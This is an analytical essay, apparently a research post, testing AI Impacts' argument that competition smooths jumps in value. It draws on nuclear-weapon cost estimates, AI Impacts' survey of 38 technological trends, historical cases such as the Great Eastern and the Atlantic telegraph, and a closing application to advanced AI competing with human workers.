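| Condition | Does net value jump? | Do buyers' gains jump? | Does relative power jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People foresee the threshold, and equal rivals can spend freely to reach it | Not much, because spending offsets most of the gain | Not much, if the price rises with the product's worth | Yes, if one rival gets there alone |
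| Nobody foresees the threshold | Yes, by almost the full gross value | Yes, unless the seller can charge the full value | Yes, until rivals catch up |
| People think the threshold has a chance p of existing, and can find out only by reaching it | Yes, by at least (1 − p) of the value | Yes, unless the seller can charge the full value | Yes, until rivals catch up |
| Rivals can copy the product cheaply after a delay | Yes, but only once copying starts | Yes, once copying starts | Yes at launch, but the lead disappears when rivals copy |
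| Two sides race for power and together spend all that it is worth | No | There are no buyers | Yes, if only one succeeds |
| One side pays full price for power, using money it would have spent on ordinary arms | No | There are no buyers | No |
| Rivals can't raise as much money as the prize is worth | Yes | Only if sellers have to compete on price | Yes, for the winner |
| Steps must follow in order, and money can't speed them up | Yes, unless enough rivals duplicate the work | Only if sellers have to compete on price | Yes, for the first to finish |
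| The project is indivisible, but people foresee it and can pay for it | Not much relative to its cost, which also jumps | Not much, if the price covers the cost | Yes, if one side completes it alone |

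## Nuclear weapons as a test case

The nuclear bomb is the only historical case that AI Impacts offers to support its argument, and it did involve a technical jump. A common way to compare explosives is by the mass of TNT that would produce the same explosion. A kilogram of gunpowder is equivalent to about half a kilogram of TNT, and a kilogram of hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive before the bomb, to about 1.8. So explosives improved about 3.6-fold in some 1,140 years. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, was equivalent to about 4,500 times its own weight in TNT, which made it 2,500 times as powerful per kilogram as hexanitrobenzene. At the earlier rate, that improvement would have taken about six more 3.6-fold gains, or around 7,000 years.

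AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports the 7,000-year figure and finds that other reasonable ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000 years. If anything, these numbers are slightly too low, because the weight used for Fat Man is that of the whole bomb, while the older figures cover only the explosive.

### The cost of a ton

Energy per kilogram matters if you want a light bomb. If you want a cheap one, energy per dollar matters more, and on that measure the first nuclear weapons look unimpressive. AI Impacts' estimates are in 2014 dollars per ton of TNT equivalent:

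| Explosive | Calculation | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | $1.18 a pound × 2,000 pounds ÷ 0.42, its strength relative to TNT | $5,600 |
| TNT | $5.20 a pound × 2,000 pounds | $10,400 |
| One more early atomic bomb | $335 million ÷ 20,000 tons | $16,750 |
| Average of the first nine atomic bombs | $20 billion ÷ 180,000 tons | $111,000 |

(AI Impacts lists the TNT figure as $10,500, presumably because of rounding.) An additional atomic bomb cost about 60% more than TNT with the same energy. If we include everything the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb, the first nine bombs cost about 11 times as much as TNT with the same energy. AI Impacts concludes that nuclear weapons may not have improved explosive power per dollar. It has no long series of explosives prices, so it can't express the change in years of progress.

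The sources are poor. The $335 million is $25 million in 1945 money and comes from a story about the Nagasaki mission. Just before take-off, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, if he knew how much his bomb cost, and Sweeney answered about $25 million. The historian Wellerstein (2013) writes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that nobody seems to have kept track of the real figure.

The TNT price of 44 cents a pound comes from a congressional hearing in 1918, but AI Impacts dates it to 1920 and adjusts for inflation from that year. Consumer prices rose by about a third in those two years, so the TNT figure should be nearly $14,000 a ton. The ammonium nitrate figure uses the bottom of a range from 10 to 15.5 cents a pound, and using the top would raise it to about $8,700 even without correcting the date. But these prices are from the First World War, and if TNT had become much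 cheaper by 1945, the atomic bomb would compare less favorably on cost.

AI Impacts also treats the project's $20 billion cost as 2014 dollars, but the Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives it in 1996 dollars. The project had spent $1.89 billion, in the dollars of the time, by the end of 1945. Converting that in the same way as Sweeney's $25 million gives about $25 billion, or $141,000 a ton.

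Grace's 2015 post on cost-effectiveness also describes an early weapon of 200 kilotons, while the later case study gives a yield of 20. She puts the weapon's cost at $25 million and the cost of the equivalent TNT at $21 million. At 44 cents a pound, 20 kilotons of TNT would cost $17.6 million and 200 kilotons would cost $176 million, so her TNT figure only makes sense for a bomb of about 20 kilotons.

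### The cost of a destroyed city

An air force has to pay for planes, fuel and crews as well as explosives. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that delivering conventional explosive cost $10 a pound, though he didn't know how reliable the figure was (transcribed in Ptak, 2019). That is more than 20 times the price of the TNT alone. At that rate, delivering 20,000 tons would have cost $400 million, 16 times as much as a $25 million atomic bomb.

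Matching an atomic bomb's destruction takes much less explosive than matching its energy, because so much of the energy is concentrated in one place. The postwar United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that causing the same damage and casualties with conventional raids would have taken 220 B-29s at Hiroshima, carrying 2,100 tons of bombs, more than half of them incendiaries, and 125 B-29s at Nagasaki, carrying 1,200 tons. These estimates assume similar conditions and the average bombing accuracy of the last three months of the war.

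The atomic bomb therefore looks much better if we include delivery, but much worse if we measure destruction. Which correction is larger depends on what the bomb cost, and some people at the time thought it cost far less than $25 million. According to an earlier post by Ptak, the physicist William Shockley estimated in late 1945 that atomic bombing cost about $600,000 per square mile destroyed, compared with $6.5 million for conventional bombing. The Hiroshima bomb flattened a little over four square miles, so Shockley's figure implies that each bomb cost around $2.5 million.

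The next table uses 1945 dollars. The last two columns show how many times cheaper the atomic bomb is than the conventional alternative.

| Conventional alternative | Its cost | If an atomic bomb costs $25 million | If it costs $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tons of TNT, without delivery | $17.6 million | 0.7 | 7 |
| 20,000 tons of explosive, delivered | $400 million | 16 | 160 |
| A raid equal to Hiroshima, 2,100 tons delivered | $42 million | 1.7 | 17 |
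| A raid equal to Nagasaki, 1,200 tons delivered | $24 million | 1.0 | 10 |

At $25 million, the two corrections roughly cancel, and an atomic bomb costs about as much as the raid it replaces. At $2.5 million, it is 10 to 17 times cheaper. Oppenheimer said that atomic bombs were more than 100 times cheaper for the same tonnage and 10 to 100 times cheaper for the same area. Secrecy prevented him from giving the bomb's cost, but the last column fits his claims well, so he may have had a similar figure in mind.

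General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, also seems to have thought bombs were cheap. Time's *World War III Preview* reports his estimate that $200 million of atomic bombs could have done everything the B-29s did in Japan. The air campaign hit 66 urban areas, so this is about $3 million per area. The three similar estimates may not be independent, because all of these people worked for the same government and could have got their numbers from the same place.

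General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, estimated that continuing to make bombs would cost $500 million a year, according to Time. At that price, a bomb costs $25 million if the country makes 20 a year and $2.5 million if it makes 200. The United States had built only nine by the end of its 1946 tests. The lower figure may have been a reasonable guess for mass production, but it is hard to believe for the first few bombs.

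The results also depend on which conventional raid you choose. On the night of 9 March 1945, B-29s dropped 1,667 tons of bombs on Tokyo and burned 15 square miles. At $10 a pound, that is about $2.2 million per square mile, compared with about $6 million for a $25 million bomb at Hiroshima. But no later raid on a city was as destructive. Ten days of fire raids on Tokyo and three other cities averaged about $6 million per square mile, close to Shockley's figure.

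Over those ten days, 22 planes were lost in 1,595 sorties, so a 220-plane raid might lose about three. Oppenheimer's $10 a pound presumably covers lost planes, but it may not count the crews' lives, and counting them would favour the atomic bomb. The Brookings Institution leaves out $76 million in 1996 dollars (about $7 million in 1945 dollars) for modifying 46 B-29s for the atomic missions, training crews and supporting them. Including it wouldn't change the comparison much.

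Development costs matter much more. The $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945 comes to $210 million for each of the first nine bombs, five times the cost of a raid equal to Hiroshima. If further bombs cost $2.5 million each and replaced raids costing an average of $33 million, about 60 of them would recover that spending. The later bombs could be great bargains even though the early ones weren't, as with the second thousand fast guns.

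### Later bombs

AI Impacts also gives a much lower figure of $400 per ton, about 26 times cheaper than TNT. It comes from an American plan, reported in 2013, to build 3,000 nuclear weapons for $60 billion:

$60 billion ÷ (3,000 × 50,000 tons) = $400 per ton.

This assumes that all 3,000 would have the B61-12 bomb's maximum yield of 50 kilotons. Some of the weapons may have been refurbished rather than new, in which case building one from scratch would cost more. On the other hand, the B61-12 was due to replace a bomb of up to 360 kilotons, so its designers weren't trying to get as much energy as possible for the money.

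Much of the fall in cost may have happened quickly, since the United States tested hydrogen bombs hundreds of times as powerful as Fat Man within ten years of the war. If so, explosive energy per dollar could have jumped in the 1950s, and comparing the first atomic bombs with TNT would not reveal it.

Delivery costs favoured the atomic bomb in 1945 but later reduced its advantage. Wellerstein notes that delivery systems made up most of Cold War spending on nuclear weapons. He thinks warheads were still the cheaper way to cause total destruction, but by a smaller margin once you include the missiles and bombers.

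By 1950, American officials regarded nuclear weapons as relatively cheap, but according to a Brookings description of the book *Atomic Audit*, nobody ever validated this. AI Impacts treats the disagreement as weak evidence that nuclear weapons weren't radically better or worse value than other weapons. The evidence seems very weak, since people can fail to check a claim whether or not it is true.

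### Why the jump was so large

Even if the first bombs were about as cost-effective as older weapons, we still need to know whether people's efforts to get them caused this. The size of the technical jump seems to come from physics. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms into different molecules, whereas nuclear weapons release it from atomic nuclei, which store far more. In a table of stored energy that Grace discusses, TNT has 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and uranium has about 80 million. The table has no entries between hydrogen, the best chemical fuel listed, at 142, and the decay of tritium, the lowest nuclear entry, at 583,529.

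A bomb could therefore waste nearly all of this energy and still be far better than TNT. The MAUD Committee (1941), a group of British scientists, described a bomb in which 25 pounds of uranium, set off by a gun weighing up to a ton, would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. Even a bomb with a tenth of the planned power would have been about 180 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

AI Impacts thinks the jump came more from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy than from the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. People often attribute the jump to critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, because there is no nuclear explosion below it.

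Critical mass still helps explain why the whole jump came at once. Grace points out that a technology with far more potential than its predecessor can start out only slightly better. For example, the first turbojet cars to beat ordinary cars weren't much faster, although later ones were. Someone might have built a nuclear bomb barely stronger than TNT and improved it over the years, but critical mass made such a weak bomb almost impossible.

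Neither explanation depends on how much anyone spent. Grace thinks that even if people had put a tiny effort into nuclear weapons every year for centuries, they would have gone straight from having none to having powerful ones. The technical jump in the fast gun example, by contrast, depends on heavy spending.

### Whether competition used up the gain

The falling-costs model would explain the bomb's poor value for money if governments had considered building one for years and started as soon as it was worth the price. Grace doubts this because physicists generally didn't think a bomb was possible until shortly before the project. Nobody had considered the investment and rejected it as too expensive, so the model doesn't limit how good a bargain the bomb could have been.

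The documents from the time mostly support her. The MAUD Committee was at first more sceptical than convinced, but its doubts were about whether a bomb would work. In the United States, Compton's 1941 *Report of the Uranium Committee* discussed bombs after other uses of uranium, such as powering ships. It estimated that separating enough of the right isotope would take three to five years, even on optimistic assumptions. According to a US Department of Energy history, the British findings then made a wartime bomb look much more likely to the Americans. So there was some delay, but nobody seems to have been waiting for the price to fall.

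The British committee found the bomb "considerably cheaper" than ordinary explosives for the energy released and damage done. It expected a £5 million plant to make enough uranium for three bombs a month, equivalent to about 65,000 tons of TNT a year. At around $4 to the pound, the plant's cost spread over one year's output would be about $310 per ton, compared with $880 per ton for TNT in 1918.

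The committee's plant would have separated uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping a uranium gas through very fine filters. K-25, the American plant that used this method, cost $512 million, more than 25 times the British estimate. It may have been built for a larger output, so the difference isn't a direct measure of the committee's error. But at least part of the bargain may have disappeared because the work was harder than the committee expected, which can happen without any competition.

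Grace also suggests that the bomb may have been an excellent deal when people first thought of it, and that the United States then paid to get it sooner, until it was only about as cost-effective as older weapons. That would be an example of competition dissipating rents through haste. Germany was the feared rival. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists warned in 1939 that German scientists might build a bomb first.

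The project paid for speed by building three kinds of uranium enrichment plant in parallel, which together made up 53% of its spending. Wellerstein also writes that after the first nuclear test, Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium from Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, into several bombs of a better design, because Little Boy used it inefficiently. Groves refused, accepting fewer bombs in order to have one sooner.

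But haste doesn't explain the near-equality that AI Impacts found. About 73% of the Manhattan Project's spending went to plants, and presumably most of the cost of hurrying did too. The figure close to the price of TNT, $16,750 per ton, is the cost of making one more bomb, excluding the plants. The average cost, which includes them, is about 11 times the price of TNT. And since nobody tracked the cost of each bomb, it is hard to see how officials could have aimed to stop spending when the bomb became no better value than TNT.

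It is also hard to tell how much of the American effort came from fear of a German bomb and how much from the war itself. Even with no rival working on one, a bomb in 1945 would have been worth far more to the United States than a bomb in 1947, because it might end the war. Wellerstein thinks Germany was not close to a bomb, because it never reached an industrial production programme. The mistaken fear could still have made the United States hurry, but it might have spent nearly as much without that fear.

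### Military and political value

The MAUD Committee thought the bomb's low cost was less important than its concentrated destruction, its effect on morale and the number of aircraft it would save. These are closer to what a government at war cares about, but harder to price.

By August 1945 the United States could already destroy Japanese cities quickly with conventional bombs. Its planes dropped 42,700 tons of bombs in July, enough for about 20 raids equal to Hiroshima, and it planned to reach 115,000 tons a month. Two atomic bombs therefore added little to the total destruction it could cause that summer. The area destroyed can also overstate the damage to industry. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that the big factories on the edge of Hiroshima, which accounted for 74% of the city's industrial production, were almost undamaged and could have resumed nearly normal production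 within 30 days.

Yet the bombs may have been worth far more than their physical effects. The Brookings Institution puts the cost of the war to the United States at about $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars, or more than $2 billion a day. The Manhattan Project cost about as much as nine days of war. If the bombs brought Japan's surrender forward by a month, they saved the United States several times what it had spent on them, as well as the lives of people who would have died in that month. Historians disagree about how much difference the bombs made, and this can't be determined from their cost per ton of TNT.

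The longer-term value to the United States is even less clear. Time's *Terribly More Terrible* reports that Oppenheimer said atomic weapons had perhaps weakened the country's general military position. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie's 1946 argument that an aggressor that had to fear retaliation would gain little from destroying its enemy's cities first.

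Nuclear weapons are good evidence that a technical measure can jump much further than value for money. Explosive energy per kilogram rose 2,500-fold, while the cost of destroying a city may have stayed about the same or, on the most favourable estimates for Hiroshima, fallen 17-fold once the plants existed. The records are too poor to rule out a 17-fold fall, which would still be a very large jump. Nuclear weapons are much weaker evidence that competition offsets gains, because the bomb was a surprise, its costs were badly underestimated, and its buyer was fighting a world war.

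## What 38 historical trends show

AI Impacts studied the history of 38 technological trends and found ten events, including the development of nuclear weapons, that each put some measure more than a century ahead of a clear earlier trend. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether AI is likely to improve suddenly, and they didn't set out to test whether competition offsets gains in value. But some of their measures come much closer to measuring value than others, so we can at least check whether those jump less.

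### How the researchers chose and measured the trends

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora. Others came from a bounty; Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that it paid $50 to $500 for a strong example. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt jumps. Then they looked for data on anything a suggested technology might have affected. If someone suggested that fishing hooks got radically stronger in 1997, they might look up hooks' strength, their cost, and how many fish one hook could catch. They dropped many suggestions because they couldn't find data.

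This method works well for finding jumps but not for estimating how common they are. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic shows how the measurement works. The fastest ships averaged about 11 knots across the ocean in 1841 and 26 knots in 1909, a gain of 0.22 knots a year. The 1919 flight averaged 106 knots. At the old rate, the extra 80 knots would have taken 361 years. Only ten years had passed, so the flight was 351 years early.

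When a trend seems to have sped up permanently, the researchers compare progress with the new, faster rate from the third point on. A lasting acceleration therefore counts as one or two jumps and then as normal progress.

These are the ten events:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
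| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 7,000 |
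| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one jump that was both this large and robust, and on average such jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress. Including smaller and less clear jumps, down to ten years of progress, there were 88 in 20 trends. Grace judged which jumps were robust. She expects more careful work to correct many details, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three of the ten events.

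### Which measures jumped

The researchers sorted the measures by how closely they track value, and by whether they describe a usable product, a basic physical quantity, an industry, or society as a whole. Most trends were product features (such as the size of a ship), technical features (such as the temperature at which a material superconducts), or product performance proxies (such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day). The robust counts below are tallied from the project's spreadsheet.

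| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more | Jumps per trend | Robust jumps | Robust jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 17 | 1.1 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Everything else | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

We would expect the gap between 4.6 and 0.3 if people can set a record in one feature by spending more or by giving up other qualities. A builder with enough money can make a ship five times as heavy, but making it five times as good at its job is much harder. Performance proxies are closer to measuring how well a product does its job.

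But performance proxies usually leave out cost, which AI Impacts' argument depends on. In the gun example, performance jumps, and only the higher price keeps value for money the same. Strictly, the argument predicts smooth value for money, not smooth performance. If performance rarely jumps, there may have been no large gain for spending to offset.

Performance could also be smoother simply because it depends on many features, so a jump in one has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose a ship's usefulness depends equally on ten features, so that doubling all ten doubles its usefulness. Making the ship five times as large then raises its usefulness by only about 17% (a factor of 5^(1/10)), even if the extra size doesn't worsen any other feature.

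The average of 4.6 jumps per product feature is less reliable than it looks. Of the 73 jumps, 46 are in the sizes of ships and the heights of structures, and many of those overlap. The Empire State Building counts four times because it set records on four measures of height. Of the 46, 19 are in the size of Royal Navy warships, and all 19 disappear if we extrapolate warship size along the steeper curve that AI Impacts found. Without ships and structures, the other eight product features still averaged 3.4 jumps each. That is about ten times the average for performance proxies, though that figure is based on only two jumps, Eli Whitney's cotton gin and the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that broke the airspeed record in 1956.

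Technical features fit the argument less well. They are at least as far from value as product features, so they should jump at least as often if distance from value were all that mattered, but they had fewer than a quarter as many jumps per trend. One possible reason is that spending more money increases size more reliably than it improves technical performance. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) writes that many records for ships and buildings seem to have been set mainly because someone had the means and desire to build something big, using methods that were already available. Nobody could have raised the temperature record for superconductors that way. The theory of the time seemed to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, and then a surprising class of ceramics raised the record from around 30 to over 90 kelvin in about a year.

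The best test would compare features with value proxies, such as the real price of books, but there are too few proxies. They are among the eight trends in the last row, which also include trends such as deaths from syphilis. All five jumps in that row are in the number of books produced, so no value proxy showed a jump. This supports the argument only weakly, because the book prices are ambiguous and there is no long series of explosives prices in which a jump could have appeared.

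### The Great Eastern

Because there are so few measures of value, it helps to look at individual cases. The SS Great Eastern is the clearest example of a technical jump that made people worse off.

Isambard Kingdom Brunel reasoned that one enormous ship would be more economical than several small ones of the same total tonnage because it would need a smaller crew. It could also carry 4,000 passengers and enough coal to reach Australia without refuelling. In the terms of AI Impacts' argument, he saw a payoff threshold and spent heavily to reach it.

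Investors spent nearly $6 million building the ship, and the expense ruined the first company that owned it. The next owners reduced its coal capacity and put it on the Atlantic route, which smaller ships already served well. Its first visit to America brought in $120,000, while they had expected $700,000. In 1864 four of the directors bought it at auction for $125,000, about 2% of what it had cost to build.

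Here spending more than offset the gain, but not because of competition, since Brunel had no rival trying to build a larger ship. He overestimated demand for travel to the East, and for about forty years nobody else thought a ship that size was worth building.

Nuño Sempere, who studied ship size independently of AI Impacts, interprets the case slightly differently. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, he suggests that one person who explores, or simply disregards economic incentives, can cause a sizeable jump, and that competition between liner companies then prevented more jumps. The Great Eastern was 211 metres long, not quite twice the length of earlier ships, and nobody built a longer one until 1899. Companies watching each other's profits would plausibly avoid such a mistake, but Sempere doesn't test this, and Brunel seems to have misjudged the incentives rather than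 ignored them.

### The Atlantic telegraph

The Great Eastern eventually proved useful for laying the 1866 telegraph cable. Of the ten events, the cable is the best candidate for a real jump in value.

The first cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed completely within about a month. Grace calculates that at that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The 2,085-year jump therefore applies only to short messages, and there may have been no progress for long ones.

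The second cable carried a short message around 2,500 times as fast as a ship. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, measured the effect on the cotton trade, which made up more than half of American exports. Merchants bought cotton in New York, shipped it to Liverpool and sold it to British mills. Their news of Liverpool prices was 7 to 15 days old before the cable and one day old afterwards.

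Steinwender collected daily prices, shipments and freight costs from newspapers for the year before the connection and the year after. The gap between the two cities' prices became steadier, and she estimated that it fell by 35% on average (reported in Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein, 2021). Exports rose on average and varied more, because merchants could now send more cotton when demand in Liverpool was high and less when it was low.

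The American Civil War had ended only the year before, so something other than the cable could have brought prices together. But Steinwender found that faster steamships had a similar effect before the cable, and that prices diverged again when the cable temporarily broke. This is strong evidence that faster news brought prices together.

She estimates that the gain was worth 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports, and that about three-quarters of it came from better-timed shipments. Since cotton was over half of all American exports, this one use of the cable was worth at least 4% of their total value. Wache (2023) found that as telegraph cables spread around the world, they more than doubled the flow of capital from Britain to the places they reached, though this happened over decades and may not have been sudden in any one place.

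Value apparently jumped, but by far less than message speed. A 2,500-fold improvement over ships raised the value of the cotton trade by 8%, partly because the cotton still had to cross the ocean by ship.

The 8% is also a gross gain, before subtracting the cost of the cable, the earlier failures and the telegrams. Telegrams may not have cost an individual merchant much, because each cotton exchange had a newsroom where merchants could read Reuter's Telegram, a summary of news and prices, for free. The cost of the failures could matter more. The American financier Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts at a cable, raising money and forming new companies as attempts failed.

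Most of the gain probably survived this spending. Steinwender argues that nobody could anticipate when the cable would start working, because ten years of setbacks had left people unsure whether it ever would. With success looking so unlikely, people had little reason to spend much on the cable. Grace attributes most of the eight-year delay between the two cables to a lack of support, which fits this explanation. If people had been confident, rivals might have competed for the route for years.

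### Crossing the Atlantic by air

In 1919, by contrast, everybody knew about the threshold. The Daily Mail had offered a large cash prize for the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, and several teams prepared to try after the war. John Alcock and Arthur Brown won in a modified bomber, taking the shortest reasonable route and crash-landing in Ireland.

The flight caused a jump because years of earlier gains in speed took effect at once, whereas in the gun example bullet speed jumps because makers suddenly spend a lot on it. Aeroplanes could have produced the same jump without extra spending, as long as their speed and range kept growing faster than the speed of ships.

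There is little sign of a matching jump in value. The prize rewarded only a single crossing. AI Impacts' data include no faster crossing until 1937, which would be strange if fast transatlantic flights had been worth a lot in 1919. The value of flying across the Atlantic probably grew as planes became safer and larger, which took much longer.

The first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, crossed a similar threshold in August 1957, but here physics made a jump in speed unavoidable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to be going fast enough at the start to coast the rest of the way. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle needs a horizontal speed of

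speed = √(gR/2)

to cover a distance R, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For 2,700 km this is about 3,600 metres per second, or 7,000 knots, which is the minimum that Grace gives for the shortest Atlantic crossing. A missile with half that speed would come down a quarter of the way across. The record average speed for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic was 288 knots, so the first missile to cross the ocean had to beat it at least 24-fold. Even a missile that barely made it would have been about 360 years ahead of the trend.

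Grace points out that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted this. Rockets were improving much faster than planes, and people could calculate how fast a rocket had to go to cross an ocean. The missile therefore crossed a foreseeable threshold, and two rich rivals were willing to pay to reach it.

The change in value is much harder to estimate. The missile reduced the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. But AI Impacts has no figures for what either side spent, and a missile's military worth depends on what the enemy has. The United States launched its first intercontinental missile in the same year, so any Soviet lead in the technology was probably short. If both sides spent heavily and ended up equally able to hit each other, the net value to them could easily have been negative.

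### Famous inventions without a clear jump

The survey also includes inventions that people remember as revolutionary but that hardly stand out in the data. Whitney's cotton gin was at most a moderate jump. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be much larger jumps, possibly because earlier records are missing.

Penicillin did not make American deaths from syphilis jump ahead by even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths fell steeply around the time it arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. Among patients who completed treatment, penicillin doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the drug before it. The older drug was terrible to take, so the main improvement was that treatment made patients suffer less. That suffering had already been falling quickly, as doctors had usually given patients mercury before the older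 drug.

In neither case does the smoothness seem to have much to do with people competing away a gain. Korzekwa's patterns suggest some simpler explanations.

Famous advances tend to have close predecessors that few people have heard of. When Korzekwa and his colleagues investigated a candidate, they often found that progress just before it had been fast enough to shrink the jump or remove it. The laser, for example, followed the argon flash, a very bright explosive light from the Manhattan Project. The Haber process for making fertiliser followed two other processes, the second of which was already more than twice as good as the first. If penicillin's predecessor had not existed, penicillin might well have been a large jump.

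Another explanation is that the first version of a technology is usually poor but easy to improve. The technology is therefore worth very little on the most famous date in its history and becomes valuable over the following years. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years.

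Both explanations can make value smooth without any increase in cost. To distinguish them from AI Impacts' argument, we would need to know whether spending jumped when performance did, and nobody has collected that data for most of the 38 trends.

Progress may also be less smooth than the lack of large jumps suggests. Grace counts 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change came with a jump. The land speed record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year until around the time of the first jet-powered cars, when it began rising by 164 miles per hour a year. On AI Impacts' main way of drawing the trend, there was no jump of more than ten years, because the new records came in quick succession and none was far above the last. If value behaved like that, a technology could go from nearly useless to extremely valuable in a few years and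 still count as continuous.

### Do trends jump less when people try harder?

AI Impacts left this question open. Its spreadsheet has columns for effort and for whether anyone anticipated the jump, but both are mostly empty. The researchers guessed how much effort people were putting into improving a measure, on a scale from 1 to 5, for only about 15 of the 88 jumps. All of these were jumps in how fast passengers, messages or military payloads could cross the Atlantic.

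| Effort score | Jumps | Jumps of a hundred years or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |

There is no sign that jumps are smaller where effort is greater. Both telegraph cables score 4 for effort, and their jumps are among the largest in the survey. But some events appear in more than one row. For example, Columbus's second voyage, which AI Impacts treats as a jump in crossing speed, scores 1 for messages and 3 for passengers.

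A larger problem is that the spreadsheet lists only jumps. To find out whether effort makes jumps less likely, we would also need effort scores for the 18 trends that never jumped. The column for whether a sudden spike in effort caused a jump, as the gun example predicts, is blank. The anticipation column is partly filled in, but it records whether the researchers or whoever suggested the case expected a jump there, not whether people at the time did.

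Going by subject, there is a hint that effort helps. Particle accelerators, chess programs and long-distance communications all had large numbers of skilled people trying to improve them, and none had a jump of more than ten years on the main measures AI Impacts used. The heights of buildings were very jumpy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argued that building height hardly followed the underlying technology at all, and expected more valuable capabilities to behave differently. (The same commenter noted that penicillin was valuable and still sat around for a decade.)

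The speed of crossing the Atlantic is a counterexample. Shipping lines cared enough about it that the fastest liner held a title, the Blue Riband, yet the three measures of crossing speed had 16 jumps between them. Most of the largest came from outside shipping, when telegraphs, planes and rockets became able to cross. The shipping lines' effort may have kept progress in ships smooth, but it could do little to smooth the jumps from inventions that replaced ships.

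### A list that nobody chose for its jumps

Sempere has also tried to deal with the selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read up on each one and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list.

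His standard was looser than AI Impacts', so he guessed that a closer investigation would find a large, robust jump in about a third of those 12. That would be 4 of the 50, or 8%, compared with 32% of the trends in AI Impacts' survey.

The one-third is a guess, but AI Impacts' earlier investigations of eight technologies on Sempere's list provide a small check. Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of those seven. Using three in seven instead of one-third would raise the estimate from 4 of the 50 technologies to about 5. With so few cases, the real share could be quite different.

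The two percentages also count different things. A technology as broad as robotics contains many possible trends, any of which might jump, so the share of individual trends with a jump could be well below 8%. However, Sempere thinks that AI Impacts' requirement of a clear earlier trend excludes real but poorly recorded jumps, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. He also warns that his interest in jumps may lead him to see too many of them.

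For the technologies with a big jump, he finds that the jump came an average of 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if it began earlier. This is roughly a 1% chance per year, but only for technologies that jump at some point.

Sempere counts radar during the Second World War as a jump. It went through several versions, each somewhat better than the last, but states funded so much parallel work that the improvements came very quickly. The effort that made each improvement small also brought them all about within a few years. Under AI Impacts' method, which compares each new point with the one before, wartime radar might have counted as fast but continuous progress.

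## The argument applied to advanced AI

Many people expect AI to improve much as wartime radar did, in small, very frequent steps. AI Impacts set out to answer the worry that even small steps could cause a jump in AI's economic value or in its ability to take over the world. It replied with the gun example, with AI companies in place of gun makers. It adds that even if value often jumped at thresholds, we would still need a reason to expect this of AI in particular.

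### Competing with people

AI may jump in value around human level because it competes with people. An AI slightly worse than a human worker might be worth very little, because employers would hire the person instead. If it became slightly better, employers might want it everywhere. This human-competition threshold depends only on people currently doing most of the world's work, not on anything special about human-level intelligence.

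AI Impacts replies that people and tasks vary. An AI might translate better than some translators and worse than others, and it might outdo a given translator on manuals but not on poems. Its value would then rise gradually as it overtook more people at more tasks. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to be nearly equal in some ability that matters for almost every task.

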